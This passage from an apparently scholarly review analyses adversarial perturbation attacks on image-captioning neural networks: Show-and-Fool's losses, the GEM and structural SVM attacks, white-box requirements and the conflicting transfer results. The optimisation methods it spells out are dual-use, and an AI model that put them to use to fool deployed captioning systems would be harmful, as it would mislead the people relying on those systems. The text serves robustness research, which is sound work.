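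The design comes from Carlini and Wagner's (2016) attack on classifiers in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Like them, Chen and colleagues keep the pixel values valid with a change of variables. They write the perturbed image as tanh(w + y), where y = arctanh(x), and optimise w. Tanh only outputs values between −1 and 1, so w can take any value and the attack never has to clip the image. Carlini and Wagner had warned that clipping after every step can work badly with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next.

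Adam, the optimiser in both attacks, keeps running averages of each gradient entry and of its square, and uses them to set a separate step size for each variable. Show-and-Fool runs 1,000 Adam steps for each value of c, which took about 38 seconds per image on a single consumer graphics card.

The attack tries five values of c per image. It starts at 1 and multiplies by ten until it succeeds. Each value after that is the midpoint between the largest value that failed and the smallest that worked. If c = 1 fails and c = 10 succeeds, the next value is 5.5, and if that succeeds, the next is 3.25. An image counts as a failure only if all five values, from 1 to 10,000, fail.

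| | PGD with an L∞ budget | Show-and-Fool |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the perturbation | Hard cap ε on every pixel value | Penalty on the squared L2 norm, no cap |
| Step | Fixed size, along the sign of the gradient | Set by Adam for each variable |
| Keeping pixels valid | Clipping | Change of variables |
| Adjusted for each image | Nothing | c |

A PGD success rate is measured at a particular perturbation budget, but Show-and-Fool has no budget, so its success rate means little without the average perturbation size. Sign steps, which suit an L∞ budget, would also be inefficient in Show-and-Fool because its objective penalizes the squared change to each pixel. The caption loss doesn't depend on these choices, so an attacker could also lower it with PGD.

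### The loss for an exact caption

The simplest loss for a target caption is its negative log probability, the caption loss described earlier. Chen and colleagues tested this, but used another loss for their main results. Before a decoder outputs probabilities, it computes a score called a logit for each word in its vocabulary, and the softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. Write z_t(k) for the logit of word k at position t, and S_t for the target word there. The logit-margin loss is

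loss = sum over t of max{ −κ, [largest z_t(k) among words other than S_t] − z_t(S_t) }

Suppose the target word at some position is "teddy", with a logit of 4, and the highest-scoring alternative is "stop", with a logit of 7. This position adds 3 to the loss. If the attack raises "teddy" to 8 while "stop" stays at 7, the position contributes −1. Chen and colleagues used κ = 1 in their main experiments, so a lead larger than 1 does not reduce the loss further, and the gradient comes only from positions where the target word does not yet lead by 1.

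The attacker computes the logits by feeding the decoder the words of the target caption instead of the words the decoder would choose. The score for "bear" is therefore computed as if the captioner had already written "A brown teddy". If the target word has the highest score at every position, greedy search will reproduce the whole target, because each prediction will start from the correct preceding words.

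Chen and colleagues prefer logits because a defence that pushes word probabilities close to 0 or 1 can leave the attacker with almost no gradient. The derivative of a word's probability p with respect to its logit is p(1 − p), which is close to zero at both extremes. The derivative of the margin loss is −1 until the target word has its required lead. The argument is weaker against log probabilities, because the derivative of log p is 1 − p. This is close to 1 when the target word is very unlikely and, in exact arithmetic, approaches zero only when p is close to 1. On the undefended Show-and-Tell, the logit and log-probability losses performed about equally well.

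### The loss for keywords

A keyword may appear anywhere in the caption, so the attack computes its margin at every position and keeps only the smallest, which comes from the position where the keyword is closest to being chosen. It then adds these minima over all the keywords.

The attack has no target sentence to feed into the decoder, so it starts with the captioner's original caption for the image. Every five optimisation steps, it runs the captioner on the perturbed image and feeds in the new caption instead.

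Two keywords can compete for the same position, a problem that Chen and colleagues call keyword collision. Suppose "dog" and "cat" are the two most likely second words. Both margins at that position are small, so the loss is low, but the caption can't start with both "A dog" and "A cat". Chen and colleagues solve this with a gate. Once "dog" has the highest score at position 2, the gate replaces the margin of "cat" there with a very large number. The smallest margin for "cat" is then at another position, and the attack tries to place the word there. An attack with the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee" made the model caption a photograph of a cake "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee."

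### Results on Show-and-Tell

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from the validation set of Microsoft COCO, a widely used captioning dataset. Each target caption was one that Show-and-Tell had produced for a different, randomly chosen image, and an attack succeeded only if the model's output matched the target exactly. They also drew keywords from these captions, leaving out common words like "the". The table gives the success rate and the mean L2 norm of the successful perturbations, on the −1 to 1 pixel scale.

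| Target | Logit-margin loss | Log-probability loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact caption | 95.8%, L2 2.213 | 95.4%, L2 1.858 |
| 1 keyword | 97.1%, L2 1.589 | 99.2%, L2 1.311 |
| 2 keywords | 97.5%, L2 2.363 | 96.9%, L2 2.023 |
| 3 keywords | 96.0%, L2 2.626 | 95.7%, L2 2.120 |

These perturbations are very small. Show-and-Tell's encoder was Inception v3, which takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 values. An L2 norm of 2.213 spread evenly over these values changes each one by about half a brightness step. Saving the image in an ordinary file format rounds each value to a whole step, which could affect perturbations this small. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images before measuring success and used a search procedure to repair attacks that rounding had weakened, but Chen and colleagues describe no such step.

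Making the model output two or three chosen keywords took larger perturbations than making it output a complete caption, even though the goal looks easier. The keywords came from captions that Show-and-Tell had generated for other images, so an attacker could always obtain them by targeting the full caption they came from. The extra distortion therefore probably comes from the search, which has to find a suitable sentence while the decoder's inputs keep changing.

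More distortion did not make the failed attacks succeed. For the 4.2% of images where the exact-caption attack failed, raising c from 10 to 10,000 increased the mean L2 norm of the distortion from 3.4 to 23.3, but the BLEU-4 score between output and target stayed at about 0.42. When the three-keyword attack failed, the captions at the highest value of c still contained an average of 1.59 of the three keywords.

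Chen and colleagues used only target sentences that Show-and-Tell was known to produce, because they reasoned that a captioner trained without passive sentences could not be made to write one. This choice makes the success rate look more general than it is. In *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) tried a few unusual targets on three captioners. Only Show-Attend-and-Tell produced passive sentences such as "A bike is ridden by a man with a dog", and none of the three produced the targeted relative clauses.

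### Attacking only the classifier

Show-and-Tell's encoder began as an image classifier, so an attacker might be able to control the caption by attacking the classifier alone. An image misclassified as broccoli, for example, might get a caption that mentions broccoli. Chen and colleagues tested this on 800 ImageNet images that Inception v3 classified correctly. They chose random target labels that shared at least one word with Show-and-Tell's vocabulary, then computed perturbations on the classifier using BIM (which they call I-FGSM) and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Both attacks made the classifier output the target label every time.

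They then gave the same perturbed images to Show-and-Tell and counted an attack as successful if the caption contained any word from the target label or its parent categories up to five levels up, such as "vegetable" or "food" for broccoli. Even so, BIM succeeded on only 34.5% of images and Carlini and Wagner's attack on 22.4%. The mean L2 norms were 15.6 and 2.87, both larger than Show-and-Fool needed for an exact caption.

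Part of the explanation is that the decoder receives the encoder's last hidden layer rather than the predicted label. The classifier computes its scores for 1,000 classes from that layer, and a perturbation can alter the features just enough to change the top-scoring class while leaving intact much of what the decoder uses. The encoder's weights may also have differed from the classifier's, since Chen and colleagues mention that fine-tuning had changed the encoders of the captioners they used. In that case, the perturbations also had to transfer between two versions of the network.

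Chen and colleagues conclude that attacking captioners is inherently harder than attacking classifiers and requires specially designed methods. Their test supports a narrower claim, that changing the label is a poor way to change the caption. They did not run BIM on the caption loss, so it is unclear whether BIM did poorly because of its sign steps or because it targeted the label. They also give no baseline for the two success rates, such as how often a word as broad as "food" would have appeared in the captions anyway.

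### Partial captions

Xu and colleagues extended the exact-caption attack to targets with gaps. The attacker fixes the words at some positions, and the captioner fills in the rest. For a photograph of a bathroom, the target "A man riding a ___ down a street" led to the caption "A man riding a skateboard down a street." The attack is stricter than Show-and-Fool's keyword attack because each fixed word has to appear at its exact position.

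The words in the gaps are latent variables, meaning unknown quantities that the attack has to estimate along the way. The probability of a partial caption is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to complete it:

P(fixed words | x + δ) = sum over all fillings of P(fixed words, filling | x + δ)

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and three gaps, this sum has 10¹² terms. Xu and colleagues developed two methods that avoid computing it in full.

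The first is generalised expectation maximisation (GEM), which alternates between two steps. In the E step, the attack keeps the perturbation fixed and estimates, from left to right, the probability of each word in each gap. In the M step, it keeps these estimates fixed and uses Adam to adjust the perturbation. The adjustment increases the average log probability of the completed captions, weighted by the probability of each completion, minus a penalty λ‖δ‖₂² on the size of the perturbation. To limit computation, the attack considers only the three most likely words for each gap, so three gaps give 27 completions.

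The alternation works because the logarithm of the sum equals a lower bound that is easy to optimise plus a KL divergence, which is never negative and measures how far the estimated gap probabilities are from the true ones. The E step is meant to tighten the bound by shrinking the divergence, and the M step raises the bound. If the target has no gaps, GEM maximises the log probability of the caption minus the penalty, which is nearly the same objective as Show-and-Fool's log-probability version.

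The second method is a structural support vector machine (SVM) with latent variables. It fills the gaps with the most likely words, searches for the highest-scoring rival caption, and changes the perturbation to raise the target's log probability and lower the rival's. A rival's score is its log probability plus a bonus of ζ for every fixed position where it has the wrong word. Suppose ζ = 1 and the target's log probability is −5. A rival with four wrong words and a log probability of −8 scores −4, which is higher than −5, so the attack continues. With this ζ, it stops only when the target's log probability exceeds the rival's by at least the number of wrong words.

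Show-and-Fool's logit margin compares words one position at a time, with the earlier words assumed to be correct. The structural SVM compares complete sentences, and the rival sentence continues from its own earlier words, as it would when the captioner runs normally.

Xu and colleagues attacked 1,000 COCO images, with five targets each, on three captioners: Show-and-Tell, Show-Attend-and-Tell, and a captioner with self-critical training. The table combines the main results with those in the paper's supplement, where they repeated the attack on Show-and-Tell with a ResNet-101 encoder, the same type the other two captioners use. Each cell gives the success rate for GEM and then for the structural SVM, with λ = 0.1.

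| Target | Show-Attend-and-Tell, ResNet-101 | Self-critical, ResNet-101 | Show-and-Tell, ResNet-101 | Show-and-Tell, Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete caption | 99.26% / 98.06% | 99.20% / 98.04% | 34.28% / 36.58% | 44.04% / 49.24% |
| One gap | 91.54% / 91.26% | 91.68% / 91.60% | 29.74% / 29.56% | 50.34% / 58.08% |
| Three gaps | 56.04% / 75.26% | 51.78% / 75.98% | 19.62% / 19.14% | 34.08% / 39.78% |
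| One fixed word | 89.08% / 85.00% | 63.44% / 56.90% | 38.18% / 30.84% | 46.06% / 28.70% |

On the first two captioners, gaps made the attack harder, although they leave the captioner more freedom, because the word that fills a gap affects every word after it, including the fixed ones. For the target "A ___ of people playing ___ game of soccer", the captioner filled the second gap with "soccer", which often follows "playing" in its training captions. The words "game of soccer" were then very unlikely, and the output was "A small of people playing soccer in a field." With three gaps, the structural SVM worked better than GEM on these two captioners. It was also faster, taking 28 seconds per image for complete captions on Show-Attend-and-Tell, compared with 95 for GEM.

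### Why Show-and-Tell resisted more

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap between 99.26% and 44.04% to when the image features enter the decoder. Show-Attend-and-Tell and the self-critical captioner receive them at every step, so the gradient for the eighth word, for example, has a direct route back to the image. Show-and-Tell's LSTM receives them only once, before the first word, so the same gradient has to pass back through all the earlier steps and weakens on the way.

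If this is right, later words should be harder to control than early ones in Show-and-Tell, and Xu and colleagues found that attacks did succeed less often on later words. The encoder cannot be the main cause, since Show-and-Tell was even harder to attack when it used ResNet-101, the same encoder as the other captioners.

Research unrelated to attacks supports this. *Quantifying the amount of visual information used by neural caption generators* (2018) reports that captioners use the image less as the sentence goes on, because the preceding words increasingly determine the next one. *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) measures the gradient of the word probabilities with respect to the image, which is similar to the gradient an attacker uses. It finds that nouns depend on the image most, and suggests that decoders tend to lose information about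 the image when they have to store it in the same memory as the growing sentence.

In the original description of Show-and-Tell, Vinyals and colleagues reported that feeding the image into the LSTM at every step produced worse captions. They thought this let the network exploit noise in the image and overfit more easily. A decoder that picks up image noise at every word is also a good target for an attacker.

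These results do not isolate the cause, because Show-Attend-and-Tell and the self-critical captioner both receive the image at every step and weight its regions with attention. Xu and colleagues noticed that perturbations for these two captioners were concentrated in the regions that received attention, while those for Show-and-Tell covered the whole image. Attacking a version of Show-and-Tell that receives the image at every step but has no attention would have separated the two explanations, but they did not do this.

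Chen and colleagues had reached 95.8% on the same type of captioner, so 44.04% doesn't mean that Show-and-Tell is safe. Much of the difference probably comes from the search for c. Xu and colleagues instead used one fixed penalty weight λ, which plays the role of 1/c, for all images. In their GEM results on Show-Attend-and-Tell, success depended strongly on λ. The L2 norms here are on the 0 to 1 scale, so they need to be doubled to compare them with Chen and colleagues' norms.

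| λ | Exact-caption success | Mean L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.56% | 8.64 |
| 0.1 | 99.26% | 4.28 |
| 1 | 94.02% | 1.69 |
| 10 | 41.26% | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1.18% | 0.27 |

Xu and colleagues also ran Show-and-Fool on the copy of Show-and-Tell that Chen and colleagues had attacked. With λ fixed at 1 for every image, the logit-margin loss had a success rate of 65.86%, far below the published 95.8%. GEM reached 71.34% and the structural SVM 49.96%. GEM did much better on this copy than on the one Xu and colleagues had trained, despite the heavier penalty. They conclude that two trained copies of the same captioner can differ in how easy they are to attack, but the two experiments also used different software and different ways of keeping the pixels valid.

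The rerun included a third loss, from an intermediate step in Chen and colleagues' derivation, which maximises the logits of the target words. It succeeded in 52.26% of cases. Xu and colleagues object that the derivation treats the softmax's normalising term as a constant, although it changes with the perturbation. If an attack adds 5 to the logit of every word in the vocabulary, this loss improves but no probability changes. The margin loss avoids the problem because it compares logits with each other.

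### Untargeted attacks and broken sentences

Xu and colleagues also tried an untargeted attack on Show-Attend-and-Tell. They minimised ln P(original caption | x + δ) + λ‖δ‖₂² with what they call projected gradient descent. The projection only keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1, and a penalty again discourages large perturbations. The attack therefore differs from PGD as Mądry and colleagues defined it, where the projection keeps the perturbation within a fixed budget.

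In one of the two results Xu and colleagues showed, a caption about a man playing tennis became "A girl" followed by the word "green" repeated to the end of the sentence. In the other, a caption about a man riding a wave became "A woman is holding a dog is playing a blue bird in the water." They explained that an image pushed out of one class in classification always lands in another, whereas every meaningful caption is surrounded by a great many meaningless ones. An attack that only pushes away from the original caption is not guided toward a sensible sentence. They considered it pointless to count how many captions such an attack changes, and took the results as a sign that captioners had not learned grammar very well.

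Two examples are too few to support the conclusion about grammar. The log probability of the original caption has no lower limit, so the attack can keep disturbing the features long after the caption has changed. The two perturbations had L2 norms of 5.8 and 7.2, compared with an average of 4.28 for the successful targeted attack on the same captioner. An attack that stopped at the first wrong caption might have left the grammar intact. Counting successes is a real problem, however. The software Chen and colleagues released also has an untargeted mode, and it logs every attempt in that mode as a failure.

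### What the attacker has to know

All these attacks assume white-box access, which for a captioner covers more than the weights of one network.

The attacker needs the trained weights of both the encoder and the decoder. Chen and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both released software whose instructions begin with downloading these weights. Knowing the model's design is not enough, because results differed so much between two copies of Show-and-Tell. The two teams reached opposite conclusions about whether perturbations transfer to a captioner whose weights the attacker lacks.

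The decoder outputs scores for numbered vocabulary entries, so the attacker has to know which number stands for which word. The attacker cannot target a word outside the vocabulary. Developers usually leave out rare words, so a particular name or the word for an object may be missing.

The attacker also has to reproduce the image size, cropping and pixel scale used in preprocessing. Show-and-Fool computes its perturbation on the pixel array that enters the encoder. If a captioning service shrinks a larger photograph, the resizing blends neighbouring pixels and changes the perturbation before it reaches the encoder. Compression and rounding degrade it further. The attacks therefore assume that the attacker can either supply the final pixel values directly or include the whole preprocessing chain in the optimisation.

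Making each target word the most likely at its position guarantees the target caption only under greedy search. Suppose the target is "a cat", and the captioner gives "a" a probability of 0.5 and "the" 0.4. After "a", the most likely word is "cat" at 0.4, and after "the" it is "dog" at 0.9. Greedy search outputs "a cat", with a total probability of 0.20. Beam search that keeps two partial captions outputs "the dog" instead, with 0.36. An attacker who doesn't know the beam size can require a larger lead for each target word, but this distorts the image more.

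Finally, the attack needs a differentiable path from the word scores to the pixels. Choosing a word breaks this path, because a small change in the scores either leaves the chosen word unchanged or replaces it abruptly. Feeding the decoder the target caption's words avoids this, since the decoder then makes no choices during the attack. The keyword attack holds the decoder's inputs fixed for five steps at a time for the same reason. Randomness in the model causes a different problem, because the captioner may behave differently on the next run than it did during optimisation. Xu, Chen and colleagues gave this as one reason their attack on DenseCap sometimes failed, even though they had the complete model.

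## 2017–2019: Two transfer tests that reached opposite conclusions

Both teams that attacked whole-image captioners also tested their perturbations on captioners other than the source model. In 2017, Chen, Zhang and colleagues called their adversarial images "highly transferable" in *Show-and-Fool*, an earlier version of their paper. Two years later, Xu and colleagues reported "poor transferability". The conclusions differ largely because Chen and colleagues measured how similar the victim model's caption was to the target, while Xu and colleagues counted only identical captions.

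### Similar captions: Show-and-Tell to Show-Attend-and-Tell

Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on Show-and-Tell and tested them on Show-Attend-and-Tell. They used an Inception v3 encoder for both captioners and trained both on COCO. Fine-tuning had changed the encoders' weights, so the two encoders were related but not identical. Show-and-Tell's decoder takes its input from the encoder's last hidden layer, while Show-Attend-and-Tell's uses the last convolutional layer.

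They attacked 1,000 images, kept those for which Show-and-Tell output exactly the target caption, and gave these to Show-Attend-and-Tell. One of the images showed a desk:

| | Caption |
|---|---|
| Victim, original image | A desk with a computer monitor and a monitor. |
| Target | A cat laying in a sink in a bathroom. |
| Victim, perturbed image | A cat is sitting in a bathroom sink. |

Chen and colleagues report three scores, each comparing two sets of captions. *Ori* compares the victim's captions before and after the attack. It would be 1 if the perturbations had no effect, so a low value means the captions changed a lot. *Tgt* compares the victim's captions of the perturbed images with the targets, and a high value means the target's wording transferred. *Mis* compares the two captioners' captions of the same unperturbed images. It measures model mismatch, the difference in wording without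 any attack.

The table gives BLEU-4 scores for six of the twelve settings. The constant c weights the caption loss relative to the penalty on the perturbation's size, and κ is the lead each target word's logit must have in the logit-margin loss. The L2 norms are on the −1 to 1 pixel scale.

| Loss | c | L2 norm | ori | tgt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin, κ = 1 | 10 | 3.27 | 0.203 | 0.109 |
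| Logit margin, κ = 5 | 100 | 10.5 | 0.093 | 0.197 |
| Logit margin, κ = 10 | 1,000 | 21.8 | 0.066 | 0.245 |
| Log probability | 10 | 2.43 | 0.280 | 0.101 |
| Log probability | 100 | 4.61 | 0.170 | 0.142 |
| Log probability | 1,000 | 10.9 | 0.095 | 0.207 |

At a norm of 3.27, the victim's captions still resembled its original captions more than they resembled the targets, but at 21.8 they were much closer to the targets. Even this largest perturbation is small by the standards of attacks on classifiers. Spread evenly over the pixel values of an Inception v3 image, it changes each value by about five brightness steps.

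The published norms for the six other settings, which combine the same values of c and κ differently, are probably in the wrong order. For κ = 1 and c = 1,000, for instance, the published norm is 4.47, but the failed attacks with the same values in the main experiment had an average norm of 16.0. The settings in the table above are not affected.

Chen and colleagues compare the highest *tgt*, 0.245, with *mis*, 0.352. They call the two close and conclude that model mismatch accounts for most of the remaining difference. *Mis* is a sensible comparison because even if a perturbation transferred perfectly, the victim model would describe the target scene in its own words. But 0.245 is only about 70% of 0.352, and even unrelated captions score above zero.

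The *ori* scores roughly show how unrelated captions score. At the largest setting, the victim's captions before and after the attack mostly describe different scenes, yet their BLEU-1 score, which is based on single-word matches, is 0.339. On the same measure, *tgt* is 0.534 and *mis* is 0.649, so the attack covers 63% of the gap between the score for unrelated captions and the score for two captioners' descriptions of one image. BLEU-4 also gives 63%. At the smallest logit-margin setting, the figures are 18% for BLEU-1 and 15% for BLEU-4, so "highly transferable" fairly describes only the largest perturbations.

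Chen and colleagues also concluded that κ helps transfer, because the log-probability loss, which has no such setting, produced a lower *tgt*, 0.207 at best. However, the perturbations that produced this score were only half as large as those that produced 0.245. At similar norms of 10.5 and 10.9, the logit-margin loss scored 0.197 and the log-probability loss 0.207. Perturbation size probably explains the difference between 0.245 and 0.207 better than the choice of loss does.

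### Identical captions: six pairs of captioners

Xu and colleagues took the three captioners from their white-box experiments and used each in turn as the source for attacks on the other two. They computed the perturbations with both of their methods, GEM and the structural SVM, using complete captions as targets.

An attack succeeded only if the victim's output matched the target caption word for word. Xu and colleagues also measured precision, which they define as the share of output words that match the target's word at the same position. Each cell below gives the success rate, the precision and the mean L2 norm, this time on the 0 to 1 scale.

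| Source | Victim | GEM | Structural SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | Self-critical | 2.34%, 0.295, 4.28 | 1.03%, 0.261, 5.17 |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | Show-and-Tell | 0.20%, 0.182, 4.28 | 0.20%, 0.183, 5.14 |
| Self-critical | Show-Attend-and-Tell | 0.13%, 0.211, 5.20 | 0.23%, 0.205, 4.70 |
| Self-critical | Show-and-Tell | 0.20%, 0.182, 5.03 | 0.20%, 0.183, 4.71 |
| Show-and-Tell | Show-Attend-and-Tell | 0.03%, 0.178, 3.61 | 0%, 0.178, 3.79 |
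| Show-and-Tell | Self-critical | 0.07%, 0.185, 3.60 | 0.10%, 0.186, 3.80 |

The fifth row has the same source and victim designs as Chen and colleagues' test, but almost no attacks transferred. The only pair with more than a few successes was Show-Attend-and-Tell to the self-critical captioner, at 2.34%. In the opposite direction, the rate for GEM was 0.13%, although the perturbations were larger. One possible reason is that the targets came from captions the source model had generated for other images. The self-critical captioner, trained to raise CIDEr, may often use phrasings that Show-Attend-and-Tell rarely produces.

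When Show-and-Tell was the victim, the success rate was 0.20% for both sources and both methods, and precision barely changed. This would make sense if the perturbations had no targeted effect and the few successes were common captions that happened to match.

Xu and colleagues found the result unsurprising. They pointed out that different captioners often describe even an unperturbed image differently, so there is little reason to expect identical captions for a perturbed one. Their explanation is close to what Chen and colleagues call model mismatch. But Chen and colleagues measured the mismatch and judged transfer against it, whereas Xu and colleagues counted every difference in wording as a failure to transfer.

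### Why exact matches are so rare

If the target caption has ten words and each transfers independently with probability 0.8, the whole caption transfers with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With a per-word probability of 0.6, this falls to 0.6%. For half of all captions to match exactly, the per-word probability would need to be about 0.93. A perturbation can therefore transfer most of the words in most captions and still have a low rate of exact matches.

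*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in research on how language models improve with size. Exact-match scores can jump while the probabilities of individual tokens change smoothly. The transfer rate between captioners might also appear to jump from near zero to a substantial level as the budget grows, even if the underlying effect grows steadily.

The words in real captions are not independent, so the calculation only illustrates how strict the measure is. In a white-box attack on Show-Attend-and-Tell with a heavy penalty on the perturbation, Xu and colleagues measured a precision of 0.58. If the words were independent, a ten-word caption would match exactly about 0.5% of the time, but the actual success rate was 41%. The correct words were concentrated in captions that matched completely. A decoder conditions each word on the ones before it, so once it has started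 the target sentence, it tends to finish it.

The larger problem in a transfer test is that the victim model may express the target's content in different words. Chen and colleagues gave four caption pairs as examples of highly transferable images, but all four would fail under Xu and colleagues' measure. For the target "A pizza sitting on top of a white plate", the victim output "A white and white slice of pizza on a table." For "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", it output "A man on a surfboard in the air."

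Precision is more lenient than an exact match, but it cannot detect this kind of transfer either. In the desk example, the victim's caption after the attack, "A cat is sitting in a bathroom sink," conveys nearly all of the target's content. Only "A" and "cat" are in the same positions as in the target, so its precision is 2/8, or 0.25. The victim's original caption, about computer monitors, has nothing to do with the target but scores almost the same, 2/9 or 0.22, because both have "a" in two of the same positions.

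The precisions of 0.18 to 0.30 in the transfer test are hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues give no baseline for unrelated captions. Most of their targets begin with "a", and a nine-word caption that also begins with "a" gets a precision of 0.11 from that word alone. The closest thing to a baseline is their white-box attack on Show-Attend-and-Tell with the heaviest penalty, where the perturbations were so small that only 1.2% produced the target. The precision there was 0.21. Of the six model pairs in the transfer test, only the attack from Show-Attend-and-Tell to the self-critical captioner clearly exceeds that figure. By this standard, the other five show no sign that the target's words transferred.

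### Comparing the budgets

The two teams used different pixel scales, which makes the gap between their norms look larger than it is. Chen and colleagues' largest norm, 21.8 on the −1 to 1 scale, equals about 10.9 on the 0 to 1 scale, which is still about twice the largest norm in Xu and colleagues' test.

However, the budgets overlap, and Chen and colleagues' results with the log-probability loss allow a reasonably close comparison because GEM minimises nearly the same quantity for complete captions.

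| | L2 norm, 0 to 1 scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, c = 100 | 2.3 | tgt BLEU-4 0.142 |
| Xu and colleagues, GEM, six pairs | 3.6–5.2 | 0.03–2.34% exact matches |
| Chen and colleagues, c = 1,000 | 5.4 | tgt BLEU-4 0.207 |

If the captioners behaved alike, Xu and colleagues' perturbations would have a *tgt* between 0.14 and 0.21, well above the score for unrelated captions (at most about 0.07) but well below *mis*. Doubling the budget would probably have helped Xu and colleagues' attacks, but budget cannot be the main reason for the disagreement, because Chen and colleagues found partial transfer at similar norms. The norms are only roughly comparable, since an L2 norm also depends on the number of pixels and does not measure how the changes are distributed over the image.

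### Encoders and the choice of images

The encoders may account for more of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues' two encoders had the same design. If both also started with the same classifier's weights, a perturbation that changes features in one would likely change the same features in the other, so the test would resemble a grey-box attack. In three examples, the transferred perturbations also disrupted the victim model's attention maps, so they affected its regional features as well as its choice of words.

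Xu and colleagues trained Show-and-Tell with both an Inception v3 and a ResNet-101 encoder, but do not specify which version they used in the transfer test. If it was Inception v3, the models in four of the six pairs differed in both encoder and decoder, making the test harder than Chen and colleagues'.

Similar encoders were not enough to produce exact matches. The two captioners with ResNet-101 encoders both receive image features at every step and, according to Xu and colleagues, came from the same codebase. This pair produced the highest transfer rate, but it also produced a rate of only 0.13%.

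The two teams may also have selected images differently. Chen and colleagues kept only perturbations that had worked on the source model, which favours transfer, while Xu and colleagues do not mention any such selection. Selection would hardly change the results for perturbations from Show-Attend-and-Tell and the self-critical captioner, since at least 98% of them succeed on the source. For Show-and-Tell, where the white-box success rate was between 34% and 49%, removing the failures could at most roughly triple the transfer rate, which would still be below 0.3%.

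The number of captions in Xu and colleagues' test is uncertain too. Their main experiments used 5,000 targets, but 5,000 targets can't give a success rate of 0.03%, since one success would be 0.02% and two would be 0.04%. One success in 3,000 would round to 0.03%. With so few successes, the differences between most pairs are too small to mean much.

### Changing the caption without reproducing the target

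Both teams computed targeted perturbations, but these can also have an untargeted effect by making the victim output some other wrong caption. Chen and colleagues' *ori* score measures this effect. With their smallest perturbations (norm 2.43), *ori* fell to 0.280, while *tgt* was only 0.101. The victim's captions had changed considerably but bore little resemblance to the targets.

Classifiers show a similar pattern. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that untargeted perturbations often transfer, but few targeted ones make another classifier output the target label. The comparison is less clear for captioners, because a new caption with a low *ori* or a reduced BLEU score can still be correct.

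Xu and colleagues report no equivalent of *ori*, and their published success rates do not show how often the perturbations changed the victim models' captions. Their result is therefore evidence against the transfer of exact target captions, but not against black-box attacks that seek any wrong caption.

Chen and colleagues' evidence for an untargeted effect is also incomplete because they did not test random noise of the same size. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the fall in *ori* is due to the attack and how much would follow any small change to the image, since the captioner may just be rewording its descriptions.

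Neither team reported how often two captioners give identical captions for the same unperturbed image, which would show how high an exact-match rate could realistically be. The teams also didn't have people judge whether the victim models' captions described the target scenes. Both checks could be done with the images they already had. Testing transfer to a captioner with an unrelated encoder and different training data would require new experiments, since all the captioners in both tests learned from COCO. Testing FGSM, BIM and PGD would too, since neither team used them in its transfer test.

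## 2020–2024: One-step, iterative and encoder attacks compared on captioning models

The transfer tests of 2017 and 2019 used perturbations optimised for a chosen caption. *Learning Transferable Perturbations for Image Captioning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks meant to cause any wrong caption, including FGSM, BIM and two improved versions of BIM. It capped every attack at 16 of the 255 brightness steps and measured how far the victim model's scores fell.

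Their source model was Show-Attend-and-Tell, trained on Flickr8k, a dataset of 8,000 photographs with five captions each. The victim model was a captioner of a different design, trained on the much larger COCO dataset and then with self-critical training. They also tested random noise, a control that Chen and colleagues had left out.

| Attack | CIDEr | Fall in CIDEr | BLEU-4 | Typical change per value | Time per image |
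|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.172 | – | 0.349 | – | – |
| Random noise | 1.155 | 1.5% | 0.344 | 9.6 | – |
| BIM | 0.942 | 19.6% | 0.288 | 10.4 | 3.5 s |
| BIM with momentum | 0.907 | 22.6% | 0.277 | 10.4 | 3.5 s |
| Show-and-Fool | 0.887 | 24.3% | 0.276 | 13.0 | 44 s |
| FGSM | 0.878 | 25.1% | 0.272 | 12.0 | 0.1 s |
| BIM with momentum and input diversity | 0.876 | 25.3% | 0.272 | 10.9 | 3.6 s |
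| Trained generator | 0.735 | 37.3% | 0.238 | 12.2 | 0.5 s |

The typical change is the root-mean-square change in brightness steps, calculated here from the published signal-to-noise ratios.

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, random noise lowered CIDEr by 0.017 and FGSM lowered it by 0.294, about 17 times as much. Even plain BIM had more than 13 times the effect of noise. These results contradict their description of the earlier attacks as "only slightly better" than random noise. The noise was smaller on average than FGSM's perturbation, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap. The direction of the perturbation clearly mattered, even though the attacker had computed it on another captioner.

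Still, the transfer was only partial. After FGSM the victim scored 0.878, not far below the 1.021 of an unattacked Show-Attend-and-Tell trained on COCO. The average doesn't show whether a quarter of the captions became useless or most got slightly worse. The comparison omits the effect of FGSM and BIM on the source model, so it is unclear how much of that effect failed to transfer.

### Was one step better than many?

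Wu and colleagues say the iterative attacks transferred worse than FGSM, and they attribute this to overfitting to the source model. Plain BIM did transfer worse, as it had between ImageNet classifiers in 2016. But BIM with momentum and input diversity effectively tied with FGSM, since the difference of 0.002 in CIDEr is about an eighth of the effect of random noise.

Larger perturbations could explain why FGSM outperformed plain BIM. All the attacks had the same cap on perturbation size, but FGSM's typical change was 16% larger than BIM's, because BIM can move a pixel value up in one step and back down in the next.

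A 16% difference in perturbation size may matter a lot. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues varied the budget of their own method, the trained generator. It cut the victim's CIDEr by 9% at a budget of 8, 22% at 12, 48% at 16 and 90% at 32. (They label the victim a black box, but the scores at 16 are identical to those for Show-Attend-and-Tell trained on COCO.) Raising the budget by a third, from 12 to 16, more than doubled the effect. If FGSM and BIM respond similarly to perturbation size, FGSM's larger perturbation could account for its entire lead.

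The sizes are approximate. FGSM should change almost every value by the full 16 steps, so a typical change of 12 suggests that clipping to the valid range or some other processing removed part of the perturbation before the measurement.

The Show-and-Fool result is weak evidence about the original attack, which sought a target caption and needed far smaller perturbations. The version in this comparison sought any wrong caption and changed pixel values by 13 steps.

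### Momentum and input diversity

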